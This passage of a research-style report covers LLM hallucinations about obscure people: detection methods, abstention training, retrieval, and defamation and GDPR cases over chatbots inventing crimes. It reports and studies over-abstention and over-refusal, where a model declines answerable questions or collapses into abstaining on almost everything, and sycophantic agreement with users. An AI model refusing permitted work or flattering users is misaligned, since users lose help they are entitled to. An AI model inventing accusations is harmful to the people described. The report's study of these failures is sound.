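| Manchester | "University of Manchester" (twice) | 0.2 |
| Utrecht | "Utrecht University" | 0.1 |

H is 1.28 here, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten different answers, so the system abstains if the developer has set the limit at 0.7. A majority vote would have chosen Edinburgh, which is wrong. If nine answers had named Utrecht and one had named Leeds, H would have been 0.33 and the system would have answered "Utrecht". A lower limit would prevent more errors but also block more correct answers.

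The grouping can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, so the program treated them as different meanings and wrongly flagged a correct answer. This probably happens often with questions about people's lives, because a model may give a full birth date in one reply and only the year in the next.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. Farquhar and colleagues also tested it on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little else written about them online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, turned each claim into questions and sampled three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy distinguished false claims from true ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.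 The test is small and uses an old model, but few other tests involve people this obscure.

Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing every pair requires as many as 90 additional checks of whether one answer implies another. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA took less computation because it needed only two answers.

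### When all ten answers agree

Now suppose the training data often mentions the researcher with Leeds but doesn't include where she studied. The model may answer "University of Leeds" all ten times. H is then zero, and the system states the wrong university with the highest confidence it can express. This test could easily miss GPT-4's mistake about Josef Kittler, whom it credited with a doctorate from the university where he made his career. A model that had learned nothing about the researcher could fail the same way by always naming the most famous university in her country.

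Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such mistakes self-consistent errors. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 matched the original. Semantic entropy detected the other errors well, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but scored only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The definition almost guarantees this result, because entropy is near zero when every sample agrees.

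In a comparison of nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed the same or rose slightly. Agreement tests may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

How common these errors are depends on which errors researchers count. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small Llama model gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. Huang and colleagues' 68% figure covers only errors in which the model had given its answer a very high probability.

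Using a second model helps detect errors, because different models often make different mistakes. When a Qwen model made a self-consistent error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained probes on the first model's internal activity, then added a second model's activity, which raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The questions covered science and trivia. Two models could still share the mistake about Leeds, because the same facts tend to be common or rare in every large training corpus.

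The spread of probability over all possible next tokens may be a better signal than agreement. Among answers with at least 95% probability, Huang and colleagues found that this spread had an AUROC of 0.69 in one model and 0.73 in another, while agreement was little better than chance. This is still modest, and the method requires access that users of commercial chatbots rarely have.

### A threshold with a guarantee

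The limit of 0.7 in the example was arbitrary. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing such a threshold so that it comes with a guarantee. In one version, the developer collects n questions that the model answered correctly and gives each a score s = 1 − c, where c is the model's confidence. The threshold is the score in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, and α is the share of right answers the developer is willing to lose. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, it is the 90th score. The system answers a new question if its score is no higher than this and otherwise abstains.

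The rule guarantees that a new right answer has at least a 90% chance of passing. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the model works.

The guarantee requires the questions used to set the threshold and the new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A developer who sets the threshold with questions about celebrities gets no guarantee for questions about private citizens. If the developer mixes the two groups, the guarantee holds only on average across them. For example, if 80% of the right answers are about famous people, the system could keep 99% of those and only 54% of the right answers about obscure people, and still keep 90% overall.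 A separate threshold for obscure people would fix this, but the developer would need enough right answers about them to set it.

This version also does not limit how many wrong answers the model gives. Other conformal rules limit the rate of wrong answers instead, but if the confidence signal is poor, they can meet a strict limit only by abstaining on almost every question.

### Confidence that does not vary

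*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, August 2026) shows that a conformal threshold can achieve little with a poor signal. For this audit, Ravikumar gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, the last 30 items in a customer's history. Each model recommended ten more items and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The customers came from a film site, a local business directory and Amazon's toy department. A recommendation counted as a hallucination if it was not in the catalogue.

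| Catalogue | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Films | 0.6% to 2.7% |
| Local businesses | 11.6% to 38.7% |
| Toys | 49.3% to 61.0% |

Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 for every model and catalogue, and barely changed for rare items. Ravikumar grouped customers by the popularity of an item held back from their history. Among toy customers, the share of Mistral Large's recommendations that were in the catalogue fell from 52% when the held-back item was popular to 28% when it was obscure. Claude's share fell from 50% to 40%. Both models' confidence stayed essentially the same.

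Ravikumar then applied the conformal rule at four levels of α, which gave 48 results. The largest reduction in the hallucination rate was 1.65 percentage points and the median was 0.02. In 18 cases, hallucinations made up a larger share of the remaining recommendations than before. The rule kept real items about as often as it should have, so its guarantee held, but it did almost nothing to reduce hallucinations.

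No choice of threshold could have changed this. If confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right, then for every threshold t that some answers pass,

P(right | confidence ≥ t) = P(right)

Suppose a model gives 100 birthdays, all with 75% confidence, and 50 of them are right. A threshold of 70% keeps every answer, and a threshold of 80% keeps none. Recalibrating the 75% to 50% makes the confidence match the accuracy, but every answer still has the same confidence. If the confidence varied at random instead, keeping the half with the highest confidence would remove about 25 right answers and 25 wrong ones.

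The audit counted a real toy as a hallucination if it was missing from Amazon's catalogue, and the language model that checked the toys disagreed with a human on 22% of a sample. The popularity groups reflect what customers chose rather than how rare the recommended items were. But none of these problems would make confidence look constant if it actually varied.

Ravikumar suspects that the models were rating how well an item suited the customer, because the prompt did not ask whether the item existed. A prompt that referred to the catalogue cut Llama's hallucinations about local businesses from 12.9% to 1.5%, although it also changed which businesses the model recommended. A model may similarly fail to rate accuracy if a user asks how good a biography is instead of how likely a particular date is to be right. Other signals are more useful, such as the token probabilities that ranked PopQA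 answers fairly well.

### Training on what the model does not know

Developers can also teach a model when to abstain through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed an early method:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set and compare its answers with the right ones.
2. Add "I am sure" after the right answer to each question it got right, and "I am unsure" after the right answer to each question it got wrong.
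3. Fine-tune the model on the result.

The labels depend on the model, so a developer must repeat the first step for each new model. In another version, the model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled "I am unsure".

On facts from subject areas absent from the training set, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model had an average precision of 77% after R-Tuning and 64% after ordinary fine-tuning. Average precision is high when right answers receive more confidence than wrong ones. The 7-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower with R-Tuning (75%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78%), so R-Tuning did not reliably improve the score.

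Asking a model each question only once gives noisy labels of what it knows, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, asked each question ten times, labelled it known if at least seven answers were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong, and discarded the rest. They then trained part of one layer to push the model's internal activity further towards "known" or "unknown". This made permanent the kind of steering that other researchers had applied while a model was running, and it reduced hallucinations by 30% to 40% on short questions. But the discarded questions are those the model gets right about half the time, and they probably include many questions about mid-career researchers.

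### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

R-Tuning keeps the right answer in its "unsure" examples, so it also trains on facts that are new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that learning such facts can damage a model's existing knowledge.

They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on questions made from Wikidata, such as who founded an organisation. A fact counted as unknown if the model never produced it in any of its answers to ten differently constructed prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested them on other questions. Accuracy closely followed

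accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model had learned, each divided by the total number of examples. The formula accounted for 86% of the variation.

The model learned unknown facts slowly, so most of the damage appeared late in training. A copy trained only on unknown facts answered 96% of the best-known test questions correctly when training stopped early, but only 56% after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage.

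Replacing the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know" also worked. With an equal mix of known and unknown examples, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 43% to 62%, while the share of questions answered fell from 100% to 59%. Extended training no longer reduced accuracy on attempted questions.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar examples teach a model to give answers that its knowledge does not support. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that new facts overwrite old ones when their subjects have similar internal representations. They reproduced the damage in a small Qwen model, whose accuracy on facts it had known fell by about 15 points from its peak. They then taught models invented facts. Those about subjects with realistic names caused forgetting that grew with the number of facts, while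 even a million facts about random strings of characters caused almost none.

This evidence for interference is strong, but it does not rule out the first explanation, because a model might learn to guess about names without learning to guess about random strings. Both studies also measured lost knowledge rather than how readily the models invented answers about unknown people. If interference is the main cause, teaching a model about thousands of obscure people could damage its recall of facts about others with similar names.

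Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during training. The model still learned nearly all the new facts.

### Rewards for abstaining and for honest confidence

Standard reinforcement learning on factual questions gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model state a confidence q with each answer and give it

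reward = y − (y − q)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p. With a 60% chance of being right about a researcher's university, a model earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and 0.24 by stating 95%. If it guesses a stranger's birthday and states 95%, it loses about 0.90. The researchers found that this reward improved calibration, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse. The model still answers every question, so the developer has to add a threshold for abstaining.

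Rewarding abstention directly is simpler, but it can lead a model to abstain almost every time. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate amount for a safe alternative such as abstaining. In a maze task, a model trained with one standard method always chose the safe alternative once it was worth 0.3 points or more. *KARL* (2026) reports the same problem on factual questions, and a search system in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions when abstaining earned only 0.05 points.

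Some training methods sample several replies to a question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If the model knows nothing about a person, all its replies are wrong answers or abstentions, so abstentions score above average whenever the group also contains wrong answers. Abstaining is right for that question, but reinforcing it also makes the model abstain more on other questions. Once every reply is an abstention, they all earn the same reward and the model has nothing left to learn from. A training set with many obscure people would make this more likely.

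Arora and colleagues avoided the collapse by maximising

(1 − k) ln P(right) + k ln(1 − P(wrong))

where k sets how cautious the model should be. The first term falls without limit as right answers disappear, so the model can't settle into always abstaining. On competition mathematics, their most cautious model cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lost only 3.1 points of accuracy. Recalling facts about people may be harder to improve, because a model can notice that a calculation is going badly but produces no working when it recalls a birthday.

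Chen and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on PopQA. During training, another model compared each reply with web pages and gave it 1 point if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Abstaining therefore scored the same as a right answer, but a penalty for moving too far from the original model discouraged abstaining on everything. Qwen3-8B answered 71.2% of all questions wrongly before training and 26.8% after. When told to guess, it was still right about 20% of the time, so it had kept its knowledge. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30 to 14, while the number of correct claims stayed just below nine.

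This reward works less well for people about whom little has been written. If the model invents a hobby for someone and no web page contradicts it, the model still receives the full reward. The researchers also discarded training prompts with fewer than three relevant pages, which would exclude most questions about private citizens.

### Searching when memory is unreliable

A system can search for an answer before it abstains. Along with PopQA, Mallen, Asai and colleagues introduced adaptive retrieval, which searches only when the subject is unpopular. For each type of fact, such as occupation, they used questions with known answers to find the number of page views below which searching improved accuracy. The system searched when a subject had fewer views than that, and otherwise relied on what the model had learned in training. This cost less than searching every time. It was also more accurate,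 because retrieved text sometimes led a model to give a wrong answer about a popular subject when it answered correctly without searching.

Page views are a poor trigger for search when a person has no Wikipedia article, as most people don't. If the system treats a missing article as zero views, it will search for nearly everyone, which is safe but inefficient. Famous namesakes are a greater danger. A system asked about a pharmacist named Elena Vasquez may look up a different Elena Vasquez, find a popular article, and answer from memory about the pharmacist without searching.

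Low confidence can trigger a search instead, a use that Farquhar and colleagues suggest for semantic entropy. This method needs no popularity data, but it fails in the Leeds example because ten identical wrong answers would not trigger a search.

Searching also helps less when little has been written about the subject. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a retrieval system on questions about pictured entities. The system answered 74% of questions correctly when the entity's Wikipedia page had more than 10,000 views a month and 41% when the page had fewer than 100. In 26% of the failures the researchers examined, the collection contained nothing about the entity.

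### Fewer errors and fewer answers

Every method here reduces errors partly by answering fewer questions. The table, calculated from published results, shows how many correct answers four of them lost. The first row comes from Gekhman and colleagues and the second from Chen and colleagues. The last two come from *To Answer or to Abstain*, which tested systems that search before answering questions that require several facts.

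| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors avoided per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" labels | 43% → 36% | 57% → 22% | 0% → 41% | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning with web checks | 20% → 18% | 71% → 27% | 8% → 55% | 18 |
| Search, fine-tuned on examples of abstention | 53% → 51% | 47% → 36% | 0% → 13% | 6 |
| Search, reinforcement learning with unanswerable questions | 47% → 31% | 52% → 17% | 1% → 52% | 2 |

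The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the questions differ and because a model that starts with 71% wrong can more easily avoid many errors. The last two rows are more comparable. Both systems were right on about 59% of the questions they attempted, but the system in the last row gave far fewer right answers, so that percentage alone is not enough to compare them.

Over-refusal means abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions and described this as over-abstaining. A low answer rate alone doesn't establish over-refusal, because the models may not have been able to answer the declined questions correctly. A better test first identifies which questions a model can answer correctly, then measures how many of those it declines.

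Yang and colleagues found that their model declined 18% of the PopQA questions it could answer correctly before they trained it to abstain. After training with each of four methods, the rate was between 17% and 22%. On TriviaQA, whose subjects are mostly better known, it was 8% before training and 7% to 18% afterwards. So training was not the main cause of over-refusal on PopQA. Even before training, the model declined more of the questions it could answer when the subjects were less popular.

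None of these training results separates famous people from obscure ones. The closest evidence comes from *It's All Training* (2026), which asked models about 600 subjects of Wikipedia articles. One model, trained only on fully searchable synthetic text, abstained on 59% of the subjects named in that text and more often on the 302 it never named. OLMoE, trained on ordinary web text, abstained on 2% of the same named subjects. But OLMoE also abstained less often on these subjects than on the other 302, despite its different training text, so part of the first model's difference between the two groups must reflect how well known the subjects were in general.

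## False claims about real people in courts and before regulators

Most tests count a wrong birthday and an invented murder conviction as one error each. The invented conviction is far worse for the person described, who usually did not ask the question and may never see the answer. A few people who were falsely described have threatened or taken legal action, or complained to a regulator. Some were little known and others famous, so their cases give some idea of whether obscurity causes the most damaging errors.

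### A whistleblower described as a criminal

Brian Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne, in November 2022. Years earlier, he had helped expose a bribery scandal involving a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), members of the public told him that ChatGPT had named him as a guilty party. When asked about Hood's role in the scandal, ChatGPT said that he had pleaded guilty to bribery and corruption and received a prison sentence (Sands, *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?*, 2023).

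Obscurity only partly explains this. Text about the scandal presumably contains Hood's name close to words such as "bribes" and "convicted", so a model could learn that he was involved without learning what he did. More articles calling him the whistleblower would probably have helped. But the model had learned more about him than about most private citizens, and the question itself connected him with the scandal.

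Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the claims, but he never sued. He told The Courier that cost was "a huge factor", since a case would have required tens of thousands of dollars (*Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*). By February 2024, OpenAI had changed a newer ChatGPT version's answers about him, and an older version showed an error message when users asked about him. These details come from 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five disputes whose publisher also sells reputation services. An error message blocks the false claim, but also the correct information that Hood exposed the scandal.

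### A lawsuit summary that accused a radio host

In May 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, supposedly the group's chief financial officer, of embezzling its money. Walters had never held that post, and the complaint made no such accusation.

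The right answer depended on the complaint, so this was not simply a failure of recall. A model could have learned everything ever written about Walters and still been unable to summarise the complaint. Walters was not obscure either, since he hosts a nationally syndicated radio programme, and OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes him as a nationally known public figure.

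OpenAI had a legal reason to stress his fame. In US defamation law, a plaintiff normally has to show that the statement was false and damaging and that the defendant was at fault. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. This standard is called "actual malice", though it does not require ill will.

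Actual malice is hard to apply to a chatbot's reply because normally nobody at the company has read it before the user does. A complaint could make it easier to apply, since the company would then know about the claim. A private person avoids this difficulty but still has to show what a careful developer would have done differently.

A state trial court in Georgia gave judgment for OpenAI against Walters without a trial on 19 May 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the court found that Walters had not shown negligence, and therefore could not show actual malice, or that the answer had harmed him. The court also held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Each of these findings except the one on actual malice would also have defeated a private plaintiff, so Walters's fame did not decide the case. 報新聞 found no report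 of an appeal by mid-November 2026.

The ruling leaves room for a stronger negligence claim. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman notes that the court refused to make developers automatically liable for every hallucination. A private plaintiff might instead argue that the developer should have taken a specific precaution, such as a consistency check, though the developer could reply that such checks also block correct answers. Goldman warns that disputes about industry standards raise expensive questions of fact, and few private people could afford to argue them.

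### A private citizen and an invented murder

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, reproduces the reply. ChatGPT falsely said that Holmen had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and that their bodies were found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that he had tried to murder a third son and was serving Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years.

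Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime. The privacy group noyb, which represents him, searched newspaper archives and found no real case behind the story, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen said the age gap between the boys was roughly right. The model may have had some information about his family, or it may have guessed correctly, since a gap of about three years is common.

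Of all these cases, this one best fits the account of errors about people the model has almost no information about. The invented story may not have involved a crime purely by chance. When a newspaper prints a private citizen's full name, the reason is often a crime or an accident. A model making up a reason for someone to be known could therefore easily produce a tragedy, and ChatGPT's reply began with the claim that Holmen had "gained attention due to a tragic event".

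In March 2025, noyb complained to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. Its *Complaint* (2025) relies on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the European data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Whoever processes the data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccuracies without delay. Holmen does not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, that anyone else read the answer or that it caused him any loss. This matters for an obscure person, who may have no way of finding out who else asked about them.

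Under the GDPR, whether data is inaccurate depends on the purpose of the processing, so a developer could argue that a chatbot's purpose is to produce likely text. That argument is weak when the company offers the chatbot as a way to get information. Correction is a harder problem because a model's weights contain no entry for Holmen that an engineer could edit. Blocking his name, as OpenAI apparently did with Hood's in an older model, changes what users see but not the weights. Training the model to decline to answer when it lacks reliable information about a person would prevent the false statement without requiring the developer to have any data about Holmen.

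OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it was still reviewing the complaint and that the version involved had since gained online search, which it said improves accuracy. An improvement is plausible in Holmen's case, because a search would find no reports of such a notorious crime, but search can also create false accusations.

### Search answers that merged identities

*Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the case of a German doctor who was a professor and head physician at a university hospital until June 2026. That August, a colleague pointed out what Google displayed for his name together with the word "Freistellung" (release from duties). Google's AI Mode, which writes answers based on web pages, called him a convicted sex offender. It said he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and accepted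 a six-figure settlement.

The events concerned another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles that Google cited did not name the doctor. The AI took his name from the user's query and attached it to the crime described in the articles. This differs from the usual confusion between people with the same name, because the two men evidently shared an employer and a senior position.

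A hospital director is less obscure than Holmen, but there was probably little text about why he had left. Newspapers do not report that a professor has no convictions. For almost everyone, then, there are no documents that would contradict a false accusation, and a question that assumes a scandal makes the model more likely to invent one.

The doctor asked Google to delete the claims on the day he learned of them. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that Google declined and that a lawyer's letter in September had no effect. On 24 September, less than four weeks after his first complaint, the regional court in Aachen issued an interim order prohibiting the statements. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* adds that the court did not hear Google first.

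The Aachen court relied on an earlier decision by the Munich regional court about a publishing company (LG München I, 2026). A user had searched for the company's name and "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. Google's AI Overview answered "yes" and associated the publisher with subscription traps run by unrelated firms. The Munich court found that none of the linked pages made this connection. The page listed first did not mention the publisher.

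Under German case law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages does not have to act until someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich court held that an AI Overview is different because it contains Google's own statements, which Google can check against the pages it used. Otherwise the publisher would have had little protection, since it could not sue the linked sites for a claim they never made. A claimant seeking an order to stop such a statement does not have to prove fault. Because the publisher had complained, the court did not decide whether the duty to check starts only after a complaint.

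The GDPR did not apply in the Munich case because it protects only natural persons. The judgment was interim, and ASIS International reports that Google announced an appeal. Together, the two rulings give someone in the doctor's position a fairly quick way to stop a false answer, but neither awards compensation.

The Aachen court thought Google could easily have checked the claims about the doctor by putting his objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the claims were false. It may well have done so in this case, but the method is risky in general because models tend to agree with users, and someone who really had been convicted could object just as firmly. Comparing the answer with the cited articles would be a better check.

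### Which cases reach a court

*Starbuck v. Google* suggests that fame does not prevent such errors. Robby Starbuck, a well-known American conservative activist, sued in October 2025 over answers from several Google models that he says falsely accused him of sexual assault. 報新聞 reports that a Delaware judge refused to end the case on 24 July 2026. The judge has not decided whether the answers were defamatory or whether Google is liable. Starbuck settled a similar claim against Meta in 2025 and became an adviser to the company.

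By 15 November 2026, no court had awarded damages in any of the five disputes that 報新聞 reviewed, although the terms of the Meta settlement are secret.

Court cases are a poor sample of the people models describe falsely. Walters and Starbuck have large audiences, and Hood held public office but still found a lawsuit too expensive. A private person also has to find out about the false claim. Hood heard about the one against him from members of the public, the doctor heard from a colleague, and Holmen found out only because he asked about himself. The number of well-known plaintiffs is therefore weak evidence of whether models accuse famous people more often than obscure ones.

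### Do warnings make a false accusation harmless?

Developers argue that users know chatbots make mistakes. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he did not believe what it told him about Walters. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) quotes the court's conclusion that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". Google similarly argued in Munich that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

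The claimants reply that readers will believe a specific accusation anyway. Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, said that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small note that it may be untrue. Holmen feared that some people think "there is no smoke without fire".

The Munich court rejected Google's argument. It compared the AI Overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. A publisher can be liable for a front-page statement that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court also observed that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. This is a strong point, because a company that promotes a feature as saving time can hardly defend it by saying that nobody should rely on it.

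The Georgia and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to. Walters wanted damages for answers given to one sceptical journalist, Riehl, while the publisher wanted Google to stop showing a statement to the public. The Munich court also found that nothing in the overview itself indicated it might be unreliable, whereas Riehl had received warnings.

How much a warning helps depends on whether the reader can check the claim. Riehl was writing about the lawsuit and could consult the complaint. An employer who looked up Holmen could search for reports of a double murder and become suspicious on finding none. But someone who checked the answer about the German doctor would have found articles about a real conviction at his hospital. If those articles withheld the offender's name, as German newspapers often do, they would have seemed to confirm the accusation.

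A standard warning also doesn't help readers tell true claims from false ones, because the same warning appears under a laureate's birthday and an invented murder. People who have asked mostly about famous subjects, and received mostly correct answers, have some reason to ignore the warning when they later look up a neighbour.

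## What a model should say about minor public and private individuals

The wording of a reply has to show which claims about a person are unreliable, because a warning that appears under every answer cannot identify them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents relevant to this wording.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the 27 October version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to communicate uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to be more explicit when an error could do serious harm. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague.

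By default, models should use ordinary phrases such as "I don't know" or "I think" instead of percentages, and should leave out inessential details they are unsure about. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the MD5 hash of a word, a 32-character string that a program can calculate but a model has to remember. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model that remembers it should give it. If the user asks for the hash of "gremlin", the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. A wrong hash introduced with "I believe" is still a violation, though a less serious one than a wrong hash stated without qualification. Questions about birthdays are similar, except that no tool can calculate the answer. A model should give a laureate's birthday if it remembers it, but should say it isn't sure when asked for a private citizen's.

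Models must decline requests for "private or sensitive information" about people, even if anyone could find it on the web. They should still give information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number, the model should give the office number but not the personal one. It is also a violation to refuse to give the office number, or to cite privacy to avoid listing estate agents in a Texas town.

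No user or developer can override the privacy rule, but context alone can override the default rule on expressing uncertainty. A private citizen therefore has firmer protection against a model that reveals a real phone number than against one that confidently invents a conviction, although the invention could do far more harm. OpenAI's general ban on unlawful behaviour may cover some defamatory statements, but the section on uncertainty covers only consequences "to the user", and damaging errors about other people appear in a separate list of risks.

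OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their limits. The version of 29 October 2026 groups the rules under five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. This could extend to someone who is absent from the conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier version and found more emphasis on not exposing private personal information, but considered the two similar in practice.

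Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have and which Anthropic uses in training. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, notes that under its account of honesty Claude should be calibrated as well as truthful. Claude also has to weigh privacy against many other values. The constitution relies more on character and judgement than OpenAI's rules do, which may help in unforeseen cases. Rules are easier to check, since anyone can test whether a model gives out a mayor's office number.

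Both documents describe intended behaviour, which models do not always match. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too eager to agree with users. This fault is especially dangerous when a user is already convinced that a neighbour is a criminal.

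### An argument for caution

The case for special caution about obscure people rests on three premises:

1. A model should state a claim as fact only if it is probable enough, and the required probability rises with the cost of an error.
2. A false claim about a person can harm that person, who is absent from the conversation and cannot correct it.
3. A model's specific claims about rarely documented people are often false.

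If all three hold, a model should state few specific facts about such people and be most reluctant to state damaging ones.

It is hard to dispute that, in general, a model should need more confidence to make a claim when an error would do more harm. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's load limit. But silence can also do harm. Someone who asks whether a new neighbour is violent may be in danger, and a true warning could do far more good than a false one would do harm. If it did ten times as much good, the scoring rule described earlier would put the threshold for giving the warning at only about 9%.

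Even that threshold rules out an invented crime with a date and a victim, which has almost no chance of being true, but it allows a vaguer accusation. Suppose 15% of men in a country have a criminal conviction. A model that had learned nothing about the neighbour could say that he had one and pass the test, with a 15% chance of being right. Most people would find this outrageous because the model has no evidence about him. At least for damaging claims, the premise needs a further condition that the probability must rest on information about the person and not just on statistics about people like him. Harmless inferences, such as that a surgeon went to medical school, don't need this condition.

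Some false claims do much more harm than others to people who aren't in the conversation. ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen as a murderer, and he could do nothing about it until he happened to ask about himself. But if a model gets a researcher's birthday wrong by a day, the error will probably never affect her. A wrong dissertation title mostly harms the user, who may cite a work that doesn't exist.

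The harm also depends on who is asking, which a model usually cannot determine. Few people ask about a private citizen, but those who do are often people whose opinion matters to that citizen, such as a prospective employer or landlord. An employer who rejects an applicant over a false accusation may never notice any harm to themselves. Considering only the consequences to the user would therefore miss most of the harm in the cases where it is greatest.

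Strong evidence shows that models are unreliable when they recall specific facts about obscure people from memory. The evidence is weaker for broad facts, such as a researcher's field, and it does not directly apply to answers that a model takes from a relevant web page.

The model also has to detect when its knowledge is poor. Kalai and colleagues point out that this can be easy for a model with no knowledge of the subject. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to work out how confident to be. By the same reasoning, a person the model has learned nothing about should be an easier case than a councillor it has learned two or three facts about.

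With these corrections, the argument supports caution about particular claims more than about particular people. A model that has learned an obscure researcher's field can state it plainly and still decline to guess her birthday. It should need much better evidence before it repeats an accusation, even one about a famous person, since chatbots have accused some people with large audiences.

### What caution costs

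People about whom little has been written lose the most when models abstain. Models recognise academics in India less often than those in the United States, so a conference organiser who asked a chatbot about possible speakers might get a useful paragraph on a professor at MIT and "I don't know" for an equally good one in Chennai. This puts the professor in Chennai at a disadvantage, but guessing would be worse for her, because the guesses about her would more often be wrong and the organiser would have no reason to look further.

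Careful wording can reduce the damage. One model in Monperrus's test replied that there was no widely recognised figure of his name, which presents a gap in the model's knowledge as a judgement of his importance. "I don't have reliable information about him" avoids that implication. When a user is comparing candidates, the model should add that its lack of information is not evidence about their merit. The inequality will remain until models learn more about such people or search for them, so the objection holds to that extent.

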